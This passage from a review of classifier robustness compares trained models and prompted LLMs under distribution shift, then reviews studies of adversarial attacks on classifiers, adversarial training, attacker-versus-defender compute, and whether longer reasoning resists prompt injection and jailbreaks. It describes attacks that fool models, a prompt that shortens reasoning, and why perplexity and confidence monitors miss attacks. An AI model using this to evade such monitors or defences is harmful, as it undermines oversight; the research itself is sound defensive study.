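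Yang and colleagues fitted a line through each model's adversarial and out-of-distribution scores. The slope was about zero for the smaller Llama, negative for the larger one and positive for Mixtral. The evidence for these slopes is weak because each model had only three or four scores per benchmark. The researchers also rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 1, so a spread of 4 points on one benchmark counted as much as a spread of 23 on another. They acknowledge that a single benchmark strongly affected the negative slope.

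One of the inputs also looks like a misprint. The paper gives the smaller Llama an accuracy of 60% and a recall of 16% on rewritten DDXPlus cases. The two figures are identical in every other row of those results, so the accuracy was probably 16% as well. If so, the model's largest gain on any benchmark would shrink to 2 points.

In several of the study's tests, fixing one problem made the other worse. An operator who adds a rewriting step to weaken attacks should therefore measure its effect on ordinary and unfamiliar messages before relying on it. Three models and two methods are too few to show whether models that are robust in one sense tend to be robust in the other.

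## Small trained models and prompted LLMs on the BOSS benchmark

The February 2023 study compared ChatGPT with specialised models that had no training in most of the tasks. In *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, published a few months later, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran a comparison closer to the choice a company faces. They trained a small model on each task and gave several LLMs only instructions or a few examples. They tested both kinds of model on data like the small model's training set and on data from other sources.

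The small model was clearly better on the familiar data, and the two strongest LLMs were usually better on the unfamiliar data. The size of this reversal depends on how researchers choose the unfamiliar data. The models rank in the opposite order on another benchmark from the same period.

### How BOSS chose its datasets

The BOSS benchmark covers five tasks with 20 datasets. Each task has one in-distribution dataset for training and testing, and three OOD datasets for testing. Three of the tasks are classification: sentiment analysis, toxicity detection and natural language inference. The other two are finding names in a text and extracting answers from a passage, where the model picks out words instead of choosing a class.

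Yuan and colleagues thought that earlier benchmarks used shifts that were too mild. Sentiment studies, for instance, often trained on film reviews from SST and tested on film reviews from IMDb. For BOSS, the in-distribution dataset had to be large and varied, and the OOD datasets had to come from different sources and differ in content. To measure how similar two datasets were, they used a model to turn each text into a list of numbers, averaged the lists over each dataset, and compared the averages. SST and IMDb had a similarity of 85 out of 100, while Amazon product reviews and the tweets in SemEval had 25.

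The shifts also had to be hard. The team trained T5-large, a language model with about 740 million parameters, on the in-distribution dataset, tested it on all the candidates, and favoured those where it did worst. After training on Amazon reviews, T5-large scored 90.9% on other Amazon reviews, 92.7% on IMDb and 89.3% on Yelp. For its sentiment shifts, BOSS uses SST (75.2%), SemEval (49.9%) and DynaSent (47.4%) instead of IMDb and Yelp. DynaSent includes sentences that people wrote to fool a sentiment model.

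For toxicity detection, the training data is Civil Comments, a collection of public comments. The OOD sets are AdvCivil, which adds typos and distracting sentences to such comments; Implicit Hate, which contains tweets; and ToxiGen, which GPT-3 generated. For natural language inference, the models train on MNLI and are tested on ANLI; ContractNLI, which contains legal contracts; and WANLI, which GPT-3 also generated.

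BOSS scores therefore measure performance under some of the worst shifts the team could find, not typical ones. If the online shop's new messages differ from last year's about as much as Yelp reviews differ from Amazon reviews, its trained classifier may lose almost no accuracy.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar datasets

The five LLMs were T0-3B, T5-3B, LLaMA-7B, and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. All five did the tasks zero-shot. LLaMA-7B and the OpenAI models also received solved examples in the prompt, either from the in-distribution dataset or, where possible, from the OOD dataset's training data. T5-3B also received in-distribution examples in the prompt, and the team fine-tuned it once on five examples and once on the full training set.

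The table gives accuracy in per cent. The two T5 models were trained on the full in-distribution data, and the other three models had examples from it in the prompt.

| Dataset | T5-large, trained | T5-3B, trained | LLaMA-7B | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.9 | 90.6 | 84.3 | 84.6 | 87.8 |
| DynaSent | 47.4 | 51.1 | 55.2 | 74.9 | 77.2 |
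| SemEval | 49.9 | 50.9 | 42.7 | 68.9 | 65.3 |
| SST | 75.2 | 74.1 | 59.1 | 77.2 | 75.1 |
| Civil Comments (in-distribution) | 88.6 | 86.3 | 89.7 | 78.2 | 60.2 |
| AdvCivil | 50.7 | 60.8 | 20.2 | 66.0 | 80.6 |
| Implicit Hate | 62.3 | 63.1 | 63.6 | 62.0 | 54.7 |
| ToxiGen | 65.7 | 70.6 | 59.7 | 77.0 | 76.1 |
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.4 | 90.6 | 39.8 | 71.2 | 68.1 |
| ANLI | 36.2 | 46.0 | 33.5 | 50.9 | 49.5 |
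| ContractNLI | 37.1 | 44.6 | 19.3 | 55.3 | 49.6 |
| WANLI | 63.3 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 53.3 | 49.5 |

On the in-distribution sets, T5-large beat text-davinci-003 by 6 points in sentiment, 10 in toxicity and 18 in inference. On the three OOD sets for each task, text-davinci-003 led by an average of 16 points in sentiment, 9 in toxicity and 8 in inference. It beat T5-large on seven of the nine OOD sets, and gpt-3.5-turbo did so on six. LLaMA-7B did so on only two, so the two OpenAI models' advantage did not extend to LLMs in general.

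The examples in the prompt account for little of that advantage. Adding them changed gpt-3.5-turbo's OOD average by less than 2 points on each task. It raised text-davinci-003's average by about 2 points in sentiment and toxicity and 7 in inference. Examples from the OOD dataset itself were generally no better, and text-davinci-003 scored 3 to 4 points lower on SemEval and SST with them than with Amazon examples.

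The size of the trained model matters more. T5-3B, trained on the same data as T5-large, averaged 51.9% on the out-of-distribution natural language inference sets, between gpt-3.5-turbo (49.5%) and text-davinci-003 (53.2%). It trailed text-davinci-003 by only 3 points in toxicity, and a wide gap remained only in sentiment.

The choice of datasets also worked against the trained models. T5-large's sentiment and inference scores in this comparison are identical to those the team used to pick the datasets, although one passage in the paper calls the model T5-base. As with AdvGLUE, a test built from one model's failures makes other models look better. If the team had chosen the datasets on which gpt-3.5-turbo did worst, gpt-3.5-turbo's lead would have been smaller and might have disappeared.

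### Scores that a constant answer could produce

Some of the toxicity scores are poor measures of how well a model understands the comments. LLaMA-7B had the highest score on Civil Comments, 89.7%, and the lowest on AdvCivil, 20.2%. T0-3B, used zero-shot, had the lowest score on Civil Comments, 10.6%, and the highest on AdvCivil, 80.9%. On each dataset the two models' scores add up to about 100%, as they would if LLaMA-7B called nearly every comment harmless and T0-3B called nearly every comment toxic.

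If so, about 90% of the Civil Comments test items are harmless, and a program that always answered "harmless" would be more accurate than T5-large on the kind of data T5-large was trained on, so accuracy is a poor measure for such an uneven dataset.

ContractNLI has a similar problem. T0-3B and T5-3B both scored 46.29% on it zero-shot, 9 points better than the trained T5-large, probably by giving the same answer every time. The sentiment results are the best evidence for the reversal. Text-davinci-003 led T5-large by 27 points on DynaSent and 19 on SemEval. It also scored 85% on Amazon, which a model could not do by always giving the same answer on three-class data with reasonably balanced labels.

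### What more training and special training methods added

Yuan and colleagues also examined how OOD accuracy changes as a trained model improves, by varying the model's size, the length of training, the number of training examples and the number of parameters they adjusted. On the sentiment datasets, and on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen, OOD accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy, as Miller and colleagues had found for images. But the slope was shallow. For models trained on Amazon and tested on SST, for example, each extra point of accuracy on Amazon came with less than one extra point on SST.

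On ANLI, accuracy first fell and then rose as models got better at MNLI. Yuan and colleagues suggest that middling models rely on cues such as shared words, which better models learn to ignore. But accuracy stayed between about 28% and 38%, and guessing would score 33%, so even the best of these models had learned little that helped on ANLI. In question answering, accuracy on AdvQA rose slowly at first and then faster as models got better at SQuAD.

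On AdvCivil the relation was reversed, and models that did better on Civil Comments did worse. The researchers attribute this to stronger models depending more on superficial cues, which the attacks remove. The class frequencies suggest a simpler explanation, which is that a model that leans towards "harmless" does better on Civil Comments, where most items seem to be harmless, and worse on AdvCivil, where most seem to be toxic.

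Five training methods meant to improve robustness added little to plain fine-tuning. The best, FreeLB, trains the model on slightly perturbed versions of its inputs. It raised accuracy on the nine OOD sets by 0.9 points on average, mostly through gains of 6 points on AdvCivil and 4 on ContractNLI. Focal loss and label smoothing, which change how training penalises errors, changed the average by less than 0.3 points.

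The other two methods lowered accuracy sharply. Random word edits cut it from 89.4% to 65.6% on MNLI, and an ensemble designed to cancel out dataset biases cut it from 90.9% to 50.7% on Amazon. The paper's toxicity scores for random word edits are identical to those for plain fine-tuning on all four datasets, which may be a copying error.

### The opposite ranking on GLUE-X

GLUE-X, like BOSS, tests models on datasets other than the one they were trained on. Yang and colleagues also used it to test the same two OpenAI models, with one example per class in the prompt and 1,000 items per task. On the OOD data, the trained ELECTRA-large beat both on every task but sentiment, where it scored 95.1% and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 95.9%. Across all eight tasks, ELECTRA-large averaged 74.7, gpt-3.5-turbo 66.9 and text-davinci-003 65.0. (The paper prints ELECTRA-large's average as 69.68 in this comparison,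 but 74.7 is the average of the eight scores printed beside it.)

The disagreement probably comes mainly from the choice of datasets. GLUE-X uses popular datasets without selecting them for difficulty. Its sentiment sets include IMDb and Yelp, on which a trained model loses little. Its inference sets include SNLI, on which Yuan and colleagues' T5-large still scored 87.3% after training on MNLI. In inference, ELECTRA-large led gpt-3.5-turbo by 11 points on GLUE-X, while T5-large trailed gpt-3.5-turbo by 4 points on BOSS. The trained models differ too, but T5-large came second to ELECTRA-large on GLUE-X, with nearly the same inference score.

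### Why both benchmarks suit trained models better than LLMs

Both benchmarks define "in-distribution" relative to the trained model's training data. Gpt-3.5-turbo's training data may include Amazon reviews, tweets and film reviews, so the difference between its scores on Amazon and SemEval does not measure robustness to shift.

GLUE-X shows that such a difference can be misleading. Gpt-3.5-turbo averaged 78.4 on the original datasets and 66.9 on the OOD ones, a loss of 11.5 points, although Yang and colleagues had not trained it on either. ELECTRA-large lost 14.6 points. Much of its loss may therefore come from the OOD datasets being harder or labelled by different rules, rather than from their being unfamiliar.

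Contamination may also have inflated the LLMs' scores, as both teams warn, because all of these datasets are public.

A high score on a familiar dataset such as MNLI can also mislead, because models can apparently answer many of its items without information about the sentences' topics. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* deleted the nouns from test items and measured how much of the models' above-chance performance remained. On MNLI, a fine-tuned RoBERTa kept 72% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 49%, compared with 24% and 25% on ANLI.

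### The comparison with newer LLMs

The closest repetition of the BOSS comparison covers only natural language inference. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, trained DeBERTa-large on all 550,000 examples in SNLI, a dataset based on photo captions. They tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash both with prompts alone and after fine-tuning on 10,000 SNLI examples. They divided the OOD sets into a hard group, on which GPT-4o-mini scored below 70%, and a milder one. The table shows average accuracy.

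| Model | SNLI | Milder OOD sets | Hard OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large, trained | 93.1 | 79.5 | 48.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.0 | 83.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.5 | 79.6 | 59.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, prompted | 82.4 | 79.2 | 76.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, fine-tuned | 92.6 | 81.4 | 65.9 |

The reversal still appears, and it is larger on the hard sets than in BOSS. On the milder sets, DeBERTa-large matched the prompted Gemini and trailed the prompted GPT-4o-mini by 3.5 points. The LLMs' large advantage therefore appears only on the hard data, which is consistent with the disagreement between BOSS and GLUE-X.

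Half of the hard sets are rounds of ANLI, whose examples were written to fool BERT and RoBERTa, close relatives of DeBERTa. Without ANLI, the LLMs' lead is smaller but still substantial, with DeBERTa-large averaging 52.9%, the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini 59.4% and the fine-tuned Gemini 65.7%. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that the LLMs may have seen some of the test sets in training.

Fine-tuning made the LLMs behave more like specialised classifiers. After fine-tuning, Gemini scored 10 points higher on SNLI but 11 points lower on the hard sets. Replacing up to 15% of its training examples with longer and more complex synthetic ones recovered less than 3 of the 11 lost points. A company that fine-tunes an LLM on last year's messages may therefore see its test score rise while the model gets worse at handling unusual messages.

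Fine-tuning can still beat prompting under a distribution shift. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) trained LLMs on one MNLI genre and tested them on another, a fairly mild shift, and fine-tuning did better overall than putting examples in the prompt.

In hate-speech detection, fine-tuned LLMs were usually the best choice even on unfamiliar data. In *xList-Hate*, Girón, Miralles and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on four others. They report AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random hateful text above a random harmless one, which is 0.5 for guessing. After training on the largest dataset, RoBERTa scored 0.872 on familiar data and averaged 0.738 on the other four datasets. A fine-tuned 24-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.912 and 0.910, respectively. The eight LLMs used zero-shot averaged between 0.67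 and 0.79 on those four datasets, about the same range as the small trained models.

Zero-shot LLMs may do relatively badly here because datasets define hate speech differently and the prompt asked only whether a text was hate speech. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) likewise found that an LLM trained on other hate-speech datasets generally beat zero-shot prompting on a new one. But that result depends on the training data. When Girón and colleagues trained the same Mistral model on a different dataset, HateXplain, it scored 0.924 on familiar data but averaged only 0.658 on unfamiliar data.

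Newer kinds of general model also lose accuracy under distribution shift. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested decision models, which return probabilities over options the caller defines without generating text. One built on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 91% on familiar data and averaged about 80% on shifted data.

### AI-text detectors on new topics

Trained classifiers can still fail badly at detecting AI-generated text. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa on four collections of human and machine writing. They measured recall at a 1% false positive rate, which is the share of machine-written texts a detector catches when it wrongly flags 1 in 100 human texts. A detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9% of machine-written reviews, but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in MAGE, a collection covering ten kinds of writing,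 from news to stories.

A detector trained on the MIRAGE collection transferred better. It caught 89% of the machine-written reviews, more than the 78% it caught on MIRAGE itself. Similarity between sources explains part of the variation. In *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026), detectors transferred better between text generators whose writing was harder to tell apart (correlation 0.755).

Shen and colleagues then changed only the kind of writing, training on nine of MAGE's ten domains and testing on the tenth, for each domain in turn. Average recall was 59%, compared with 80% when training covered all ten. Recall on news summaries was 27%.

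Across 10,000 texts from the held-out domains, 99.4% of the detectors' predictions had a stated confidence of at least 95%, but only 69% of those were right. Nearly all the errors were human-written texts labelled machine-written. The detectors made this error with near certainty on 60.4% of the human-written texts. A monitor that passed every answer above 95% confidence would have let these errors through.

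Adding more training collections helped but left a large gap. Adapting the detector with ten labelled examples per class from the new domain and combining it with the original worked better, raising average recall from 59% to 69%. The study did not test prompted LLMs as detectors.

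## Whether larger classifiers are harder to fool

On the BOSS benchmark, the larger of two models trained on the same data was more accurate on eight of the nine unfamiliar datasets. Fixed collections of adversarial examples such as AdvGLUE can't show whether size also helps against an attacker, because they contain edits that fooled models other than the one being tested.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran new attacks against every model they tested. They varied the size of the model and how much computation the attacker and defender used. Larger models were much harder to fool on some tasks and no harder on others. Training on attacked examples protected models of every size, but mainly against attacks similar to those used in training.

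### A new attack for every model

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, into classifiers, using 20,000 labelled examples of one task for each. The Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 ones from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. All the Pythia models were first trained on the same text, so differences between them mostly reflect size. Although the largest models began as LLMs, all of them became specialised classifiers, so the results don't directly show how size affects the robustness of a model that works from instructions alone.

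The table gives the accuracy of the smallest and largest models before any attack, in per cent.

| Task | What the classifier decides | Pythia 7.6M | Pythia 11.6B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0 | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1 | 95.5 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| Helpful | In which of two chats the assistant is more helpful | 60.9 | 60.9 | 67.0 | 71.0 |
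| Harmless | In which of two chats the assistant is more harmless | 59.4 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 71.0 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5 | 99.5 | not tested | not tested |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6 | 96.0 | not tested | not tested |

The researchers used three automated attacks. The strongest needs access to the model's parameters. Anyone who downloads an open model has that access, but a customer of the online shop does not. The other two attacks need only the model's outputs. Each attack works by repeated attempts, or iterations, so an attacker with more compute can run more of them and mount a stronger attack.

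The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the model had classified the item correctly beforehand. Otherwise a mistake could reflect a lack of ability instead of a lack of robustness, which was the problem with the error rates in the first ChatGPT study. The labels are also more reliable than those in AdvGLUE++, because the attacks cannot change the right answer in PasswordMatch or WordLength, and the researchers checked samples from the other tasks by hand.

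### Size without adversarial training

On IMDB, the strongest attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Given their accuracies before the attack, the smallest model had almost no correct answers left, while the largest still classified more than 76% of the reviews correctly.

This pattern doesn't hold reliably on the other tasks. On Spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, larger models were no harder to fool. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger ones were somewhat harder to fool on IMDB and Harmless, but not on Spam and not clearly on Helpful. Size made less difference in this family, partly because the range of sizes is narrower. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's huge training set, much of it written by larger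 models, also reduced the effect of size.

Ordinary test accuracy would not have revealed these results. On IMDB, the models differed by 9 points in accuracy before the attack but by about 80 points in attack success. On WordLength, the larger model was 8 points more accurate but no more robust. A company that picks the classifier with the best score on ordinary messages may therefore get no extra protection against attackers.

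Only comparisons within a task are meaningful, because the attack ran for ten iterations on IMDB, Spam and PasswordMatch and for two on the rest. The results for Helpful and Harmless are also harder to interpret. A model that is right 61% of the time when choosing between two answers probably gets many of them right by luck, and a weak attack may be enough to change those answers.

### How success grows with the attacker's compute

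Attack success rose much more regularly with the attacker's compute than it fell with model size. Howe and colleagues describe the relation with a straight line:

$$\log_{10}\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} = a\,\log_{10}\kappa + b$$

Here ρ is the attack success rate, κ is the compute spent on the attack, and a and b are constants fitted for each model. The fraction ρ/(1−ρ) is the odds of success. If a is 0.5 and the attack succeeds 10% of the time, the odds are 1 to 9. A hundred times more compute multiplies the odds by 10, which raises the success rate to about 53%. A classifier that is rarely fooled in a short test may be fooled much more often by an attacker who spends more compute.

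A smaller value of a means that the attacker gains less from extra compute. With the strongest attack on Pythia, a was generally smaller for larger models on the four tasks that use natural text, but had little relation to model size on PasswordMatch and WordLength. On Spam, however, the second-strongest attack gained more from extra compute against larger Pythia models.

The number of iterations an attack needs is a better sign of robustness than the total compute it uses. A larger model always takes more compute to attack, because every attempt involves running it, but its operator also needs more compute to run it. Attacks on larger Pythia models needed more iterations, while attacks on Qwen2.5 models of different sizes needed about the same number.

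How much a chatbot's size protects it also depends on the kind of attack. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi et al., 2026) measured the compute needed to make Qwen2.5 models comply with harmful requests half the time. Going from 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters raised the compute needed 20-fold for a compute-intensive attack, but less than threefold for an attack that uses little compute. Much of the 20-fold increase probably comes from running a model 14 times larger. With ten attempts, the low-compute attack still succeeded against the larger model more than 90% of the time.

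Some theory supports the idea that larger classifiers are harder to fool. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) shows mathematically that greater capacity can make linear models more robust, but these models are far simpler than LLMs. The paper also tests the theory on text, using a fixed BERT model, and presents this as a stress test rather than a validation.

### The same question for T5, OPT and Llama

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared three other families of open models in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned each model on five classification tasks and attacked it by replacing words with similar ones. Two of the tasks used the film reviews of IMDB and SST-2. In MRPC, the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing, and in AGNews and DBpedia it identifies a text's topic. The table shows the attack success rate in per cent, again counting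 only items the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | IMDB | SST-2 | MRPC | AGNews | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 60M | 84.9 | 73.0 | 95.9 | 58.1 | 59.5 |
| T5 770M | 83.1 | 94.0 | 77.7 | 29.0 | 24.6 |
| T5 11B | 66.0 | 76.7 | 92.0 | 15.3 | 11.1 |
| OPT 125M | 23.0 | 15.9 | 21.8 | 25.9 | 27.9 |
| OPT 1.3B | 18.6 | 12.9 | 15.5 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| OPT 13B | 15.0 | 18.5 | 11.6 | 18.1 | 20.2 |
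| Llama 7B | 13.5 | 15.3 | 11.0 | 21.6 | 23.3 |
| Llama 13B | 13.0 | 15.7 | 11.9 | 17.7 | 26.6 |

Size helped more consistently here than in the Pythia experiments, but not on every task. The largest T5 and OPT models were harder to fool than the smallest on four of the five tasks and easier to fool on SST-2. The two Llama models were within a point of each other on three tasks, and each did better on one of the other two.

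Two of the T5 11B figures look like errors. Another table in the paper lists its IMDB rate as 47.5% and gives 66.0% as the rate for Flan-T5, a version trained to follow instructions. On AGNews, T5 11B's accuracies before and after the attack imply a success rate of 8.1%, not 15.3%. Either correction would make the benefit of size look larger.

Attack success varies more between model families than within them. On IMDB, the attack succeeded less often against the smallest OPT model than against a T5 model with almost 90 times as many parameters. Yang and colleagues attribute this to architecture, but the attack also replaced a larger share of the words in T5's inputs, so the families may not have faced equally strong attacks. Some of the replacements probably also changed the correct answer. In one MRPC example, the attack replaced "culvert" with "drains" in the first sentence and "septic"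 in the second, so a reader could reasonably decide that the sentences no longer match.

How developers adapt a model can matter as much as its size. Howe and colleagues gave their models an output layer restricted to the listed classes. Doing the same to the smallest OPT model raised its ordinary accuracy on IMDB from 86% to 91%, but also raised the attack success rate from 23% to 32%. In the 13-billion-parameter version, the attack success rate rose by only about 1 point. Storing a model's parameters at lower precision to save memory made little difference.

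### Training on attacked examples

Since size is an unreliable defence, developers usually turn to adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs with their correct labels to the training data. It is a practical way to lower the worst-case loss. Howe and colleagues started from their fine-tuned classifiers and repeated the following steps:

1. Attack 200 training examples, with the current version of the classifier as the target, and add the results to a pool.
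2. Put together 1,000 examples, using up to 800 from the pool and taking the rest from the original training data. Once the pool is large enough to allow a choice, favour recent examples and those the model handles badly.
3. Train the classifier on these 1,000 examples.
4. Save this version and start the next round with a slightly stronger attack.

Each round needs newly attacked examples because an attack that worked on an earlier version of the classifier may no longer work. The attacks grew from 8 to 64 iterations during training, and the final tests used up to 128.

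On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But they needed more compute in total, because each round uses more with a larger model. Models that were more robust at the start remained more robust, but the gap did not widen.

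*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) used the public data from these runs to estimate how fast the compute needed for robustness grows with model size. The analysis covers Pythia models from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and Canale registered the method before looking at the outcomes. On Spam, the compute needed to reduce attack success to 10% grew as N^0.60, where N is the number of parameters. The largest model is about 340 times the size of the smallest, so it needed about 33 times as much compute (12 to 95 times, given the 95% confidence interval for the exponent), but only about a twelfth as many training examples.

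Pretraining, the initial training on general text, takes 340 times as much compute for the largest model as for the smallest. The compute needed for the defence grows more slowly, so it falls from about 0.3% of pretraining compute to 0.03%. This matters to a developer that pays for pretraining, but a business that downloads a finished model pays only for the defence, which is more expensive for a larger model.

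The exponent was lower on the other three tasks, between 0.35 and 0.49. However, small models trained for more rounds than large ones, against attacks that strengthened more slowly, which may have inflated the small models' compute figures. Canale notes that this would make the exponent too low, and the four models that shared a training schedule are too few to show whether it did.

### Protection against a different attack

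Adversarial training requires knowing the set of possible alterations in advance, but a developer rarely knows which attack will come. OpenAI researchers call this requirement the method's fundamental drawback in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025). Howe and colleagues tested how much protection remains when the attack changes.

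Training against the strongest attack also protected models of all sizes against a weaker attack and against a version of the same attack with twice as many iterations. Training against the weakest attack gave much less protection. The strongest attack succeeded more than 95% of the time against small models before this training, and still up to about 75% of the time after it. Large models gained even less. In Canale's analysis, the attack's success rate never fell to the 10% target for any model trained this way, and the lowest rates were 15 to 35%.

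The defence depended heavily on the position of the attack text, which always came at the end of the input in training. When the researchers moved it to 90% of the way through, large Pythia models kept most of their protection on Spam, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they moved it to the beginning, the training didn't reliably protect models of any size, although they ran this test only once per model. Size therefore helps a defence work against slightly different attacks, but doesn't make it work against all of them.

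Training against several kinds of attack at once may help more. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) studied models that score texts, such as those that rank search results. Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others, but combining methods gave stronger protection and also improved performance on ordinary inputs. The developer still has to choose which attacks to train against.

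A runtime monitor might catch attacks that succeed despite training, but the simplest candidate performed poorly. Howe and colleagues tested a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns an unusually low probability. They applied their second-strongest attack to 21 inputs. The attack lowered the probability of the least probable passage in only 2 of them, and of the whole text in 9. The probability of ordinary inputs varied so much that any threshold would either miss many attacks or flag many harmless messages. The sample is small, but it shows that an attacked message need not be improbable enough for this kind of filter to flag it.

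### Whether extra compute favours attack or defence

Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides directly. For each model, they asked how much compute an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after different amounts of adversarial training. On logarithmic axes the results lie roughly on a line, which corresponds to a power law:

$$A = k\,D^{s}$$

D is the compute the defender has spent on adversarial training, A is the compute the attacker then needs, and k and s are constants for a given model. The exponent s is the slope of the line. At s = 1, doubling D would double A, so neither side would gain an advantage.

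The slope was below 1 for every model size in the study. If the slope were 0.5, for example, doubling the defender's compute would multiply the compute the attacker needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. The defender would have to use four times as much compute to double what the attacker needs, and 100 times as much to raise it tenfold. If both sides doubled their compute, the attacker would be better off than before. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

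Even with a slope below 1, an attacker can need more compute than the defender, because the defender trains the model once, while the attacker in these experiments has to run a new search for every message. On Spam, adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute reduced one attack's success rate from 50% to under 10%. That attack used a tenth as much compute per message as the entire defence, so after ten messages an attacker would have used as much compute as the defender and succeeded less than once on average. The attacker would need less compute if they could reuse the same text on many messages or prepare it on a smaller model, as the transfer from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4 showed is possible.

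The case for larger models is that they may have a higher k, which would mean an attacker needs more compute to overcome the same amount of defence compute, even though s is still below 1. Howe and colleagues saw the lines shift in this direction as Pythia models grew. They argue that if the trend continues, large enough models with adversarial training could eventually take more compute to attack than to defend.

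This claim depends on two demanding conditions. The trend would have to hold far beyond 11.6 billion parameters, and the attacker would have to use a method that the training covers. Better methods could also help either the attacker or the defender. Howe and colleagues point out that more efficient ways of generating attacked examples already exist and might improve the defender's slope.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

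A reasoning model is an LLM that works through intermediate steps before it answers. Its operator can let it reason for longer, which uses more compute on each message but requires no more training. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether longer reasoning makes two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, harder to fool.

In the main experiments, models had to solve a mathematical problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attack's success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The models had no adversarial training for these tasks and no information about the attack.

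The effect was less dramatic in tests with people. Forty testers tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at each of the three middle levels, and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers reused prompts that had succeeded at other levels, 36% worked at the lowest level and 19 to 21% at the top three. With only 80 prompts per level, the differences among the top three could easily be due to chance.

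Longer reasoning helped most when the model had a clear rule to apply. It did not help when attackers reworded harmful requests so that even people could disagree about whether an answer broke the rules. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in open models. Raising the limit on QwQ-32B's reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens (words or parts of words) increased the share of injected instructions it correctly ignored from about 35% to 75%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed in the models tested.

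Wu and colleagues also found that longer reasoning is riskier if attackers can read it, because it is more likely to contain forbidden content. This matters less for a classifier that shows users only a label.

Much of this evidence concerns instructions hidden in the input, which a model can recognise and disregard. If an attacker instead changes a few words in a complaint to mislead the model, there is no instruction to disregard. The closest test to ordinary classification used images that an attacker had subtly altered, and more reasoning helped only a little. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the attack success rate against OpenAI's model fell only from 46% to 39% with the maximum amount of reasoning.

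McDonald and colleagues argue that reasoning can help only if the model already interprets the attacked input well enough to follow its instructions. In their experiments, extra compute at inference did little for image models without adversarial training and much more for models that had it. In one case, they adversarially trained the image-processing part of a reasoning model that had gained little from longer reasoning, and longer reasoning then made it significantly more robust. If the same holds for text, longer reasoning would supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

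Reasoning also gives attackers a new target. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that made o1-mini reason less, which made it easier to fool. At most settings, attacks also succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning, where the model seemed to be stuck in unproductive loops. A runtime monitor could therefore track the length of the reasoning, and the researchers suggest flagging cases where it is unusually short.

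Work from 2026 gives little reason to expect reasoning to improve classification much. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested LLMs as detectors of malicious prompts, and turning on reasoning lowered the F1 score of every model in the comparison. Reasoning was limited to 1,024 tokens for the Gemini and Claude models and set to "low" for the GPT models, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from much longer reasoning. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined defences that change how a reasoning model thinks when it receives a request. They either had little effect or reduced attack success by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. In a classifier that screens messages, the second outcome would mean more false alarms.

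## Replacing trained classifiers with general decision models in 24 published papers

In the comparisons so far, researchers mostly trained the specialised classifiers themselves or borrowed ones built for another task. Šuppa and Kopčan (2026), in *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, instead took 24 published papers, replaced the model that made each paper's predictions with a general model given only instructions, and scored the replacement on the paper's own test.

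The general model matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where that method had trained on the task's labels. The text in these tests was mostly ordinary. The general model's most common problem was that annotators had followed rules that the label names do not convey.

### What a decision model returns

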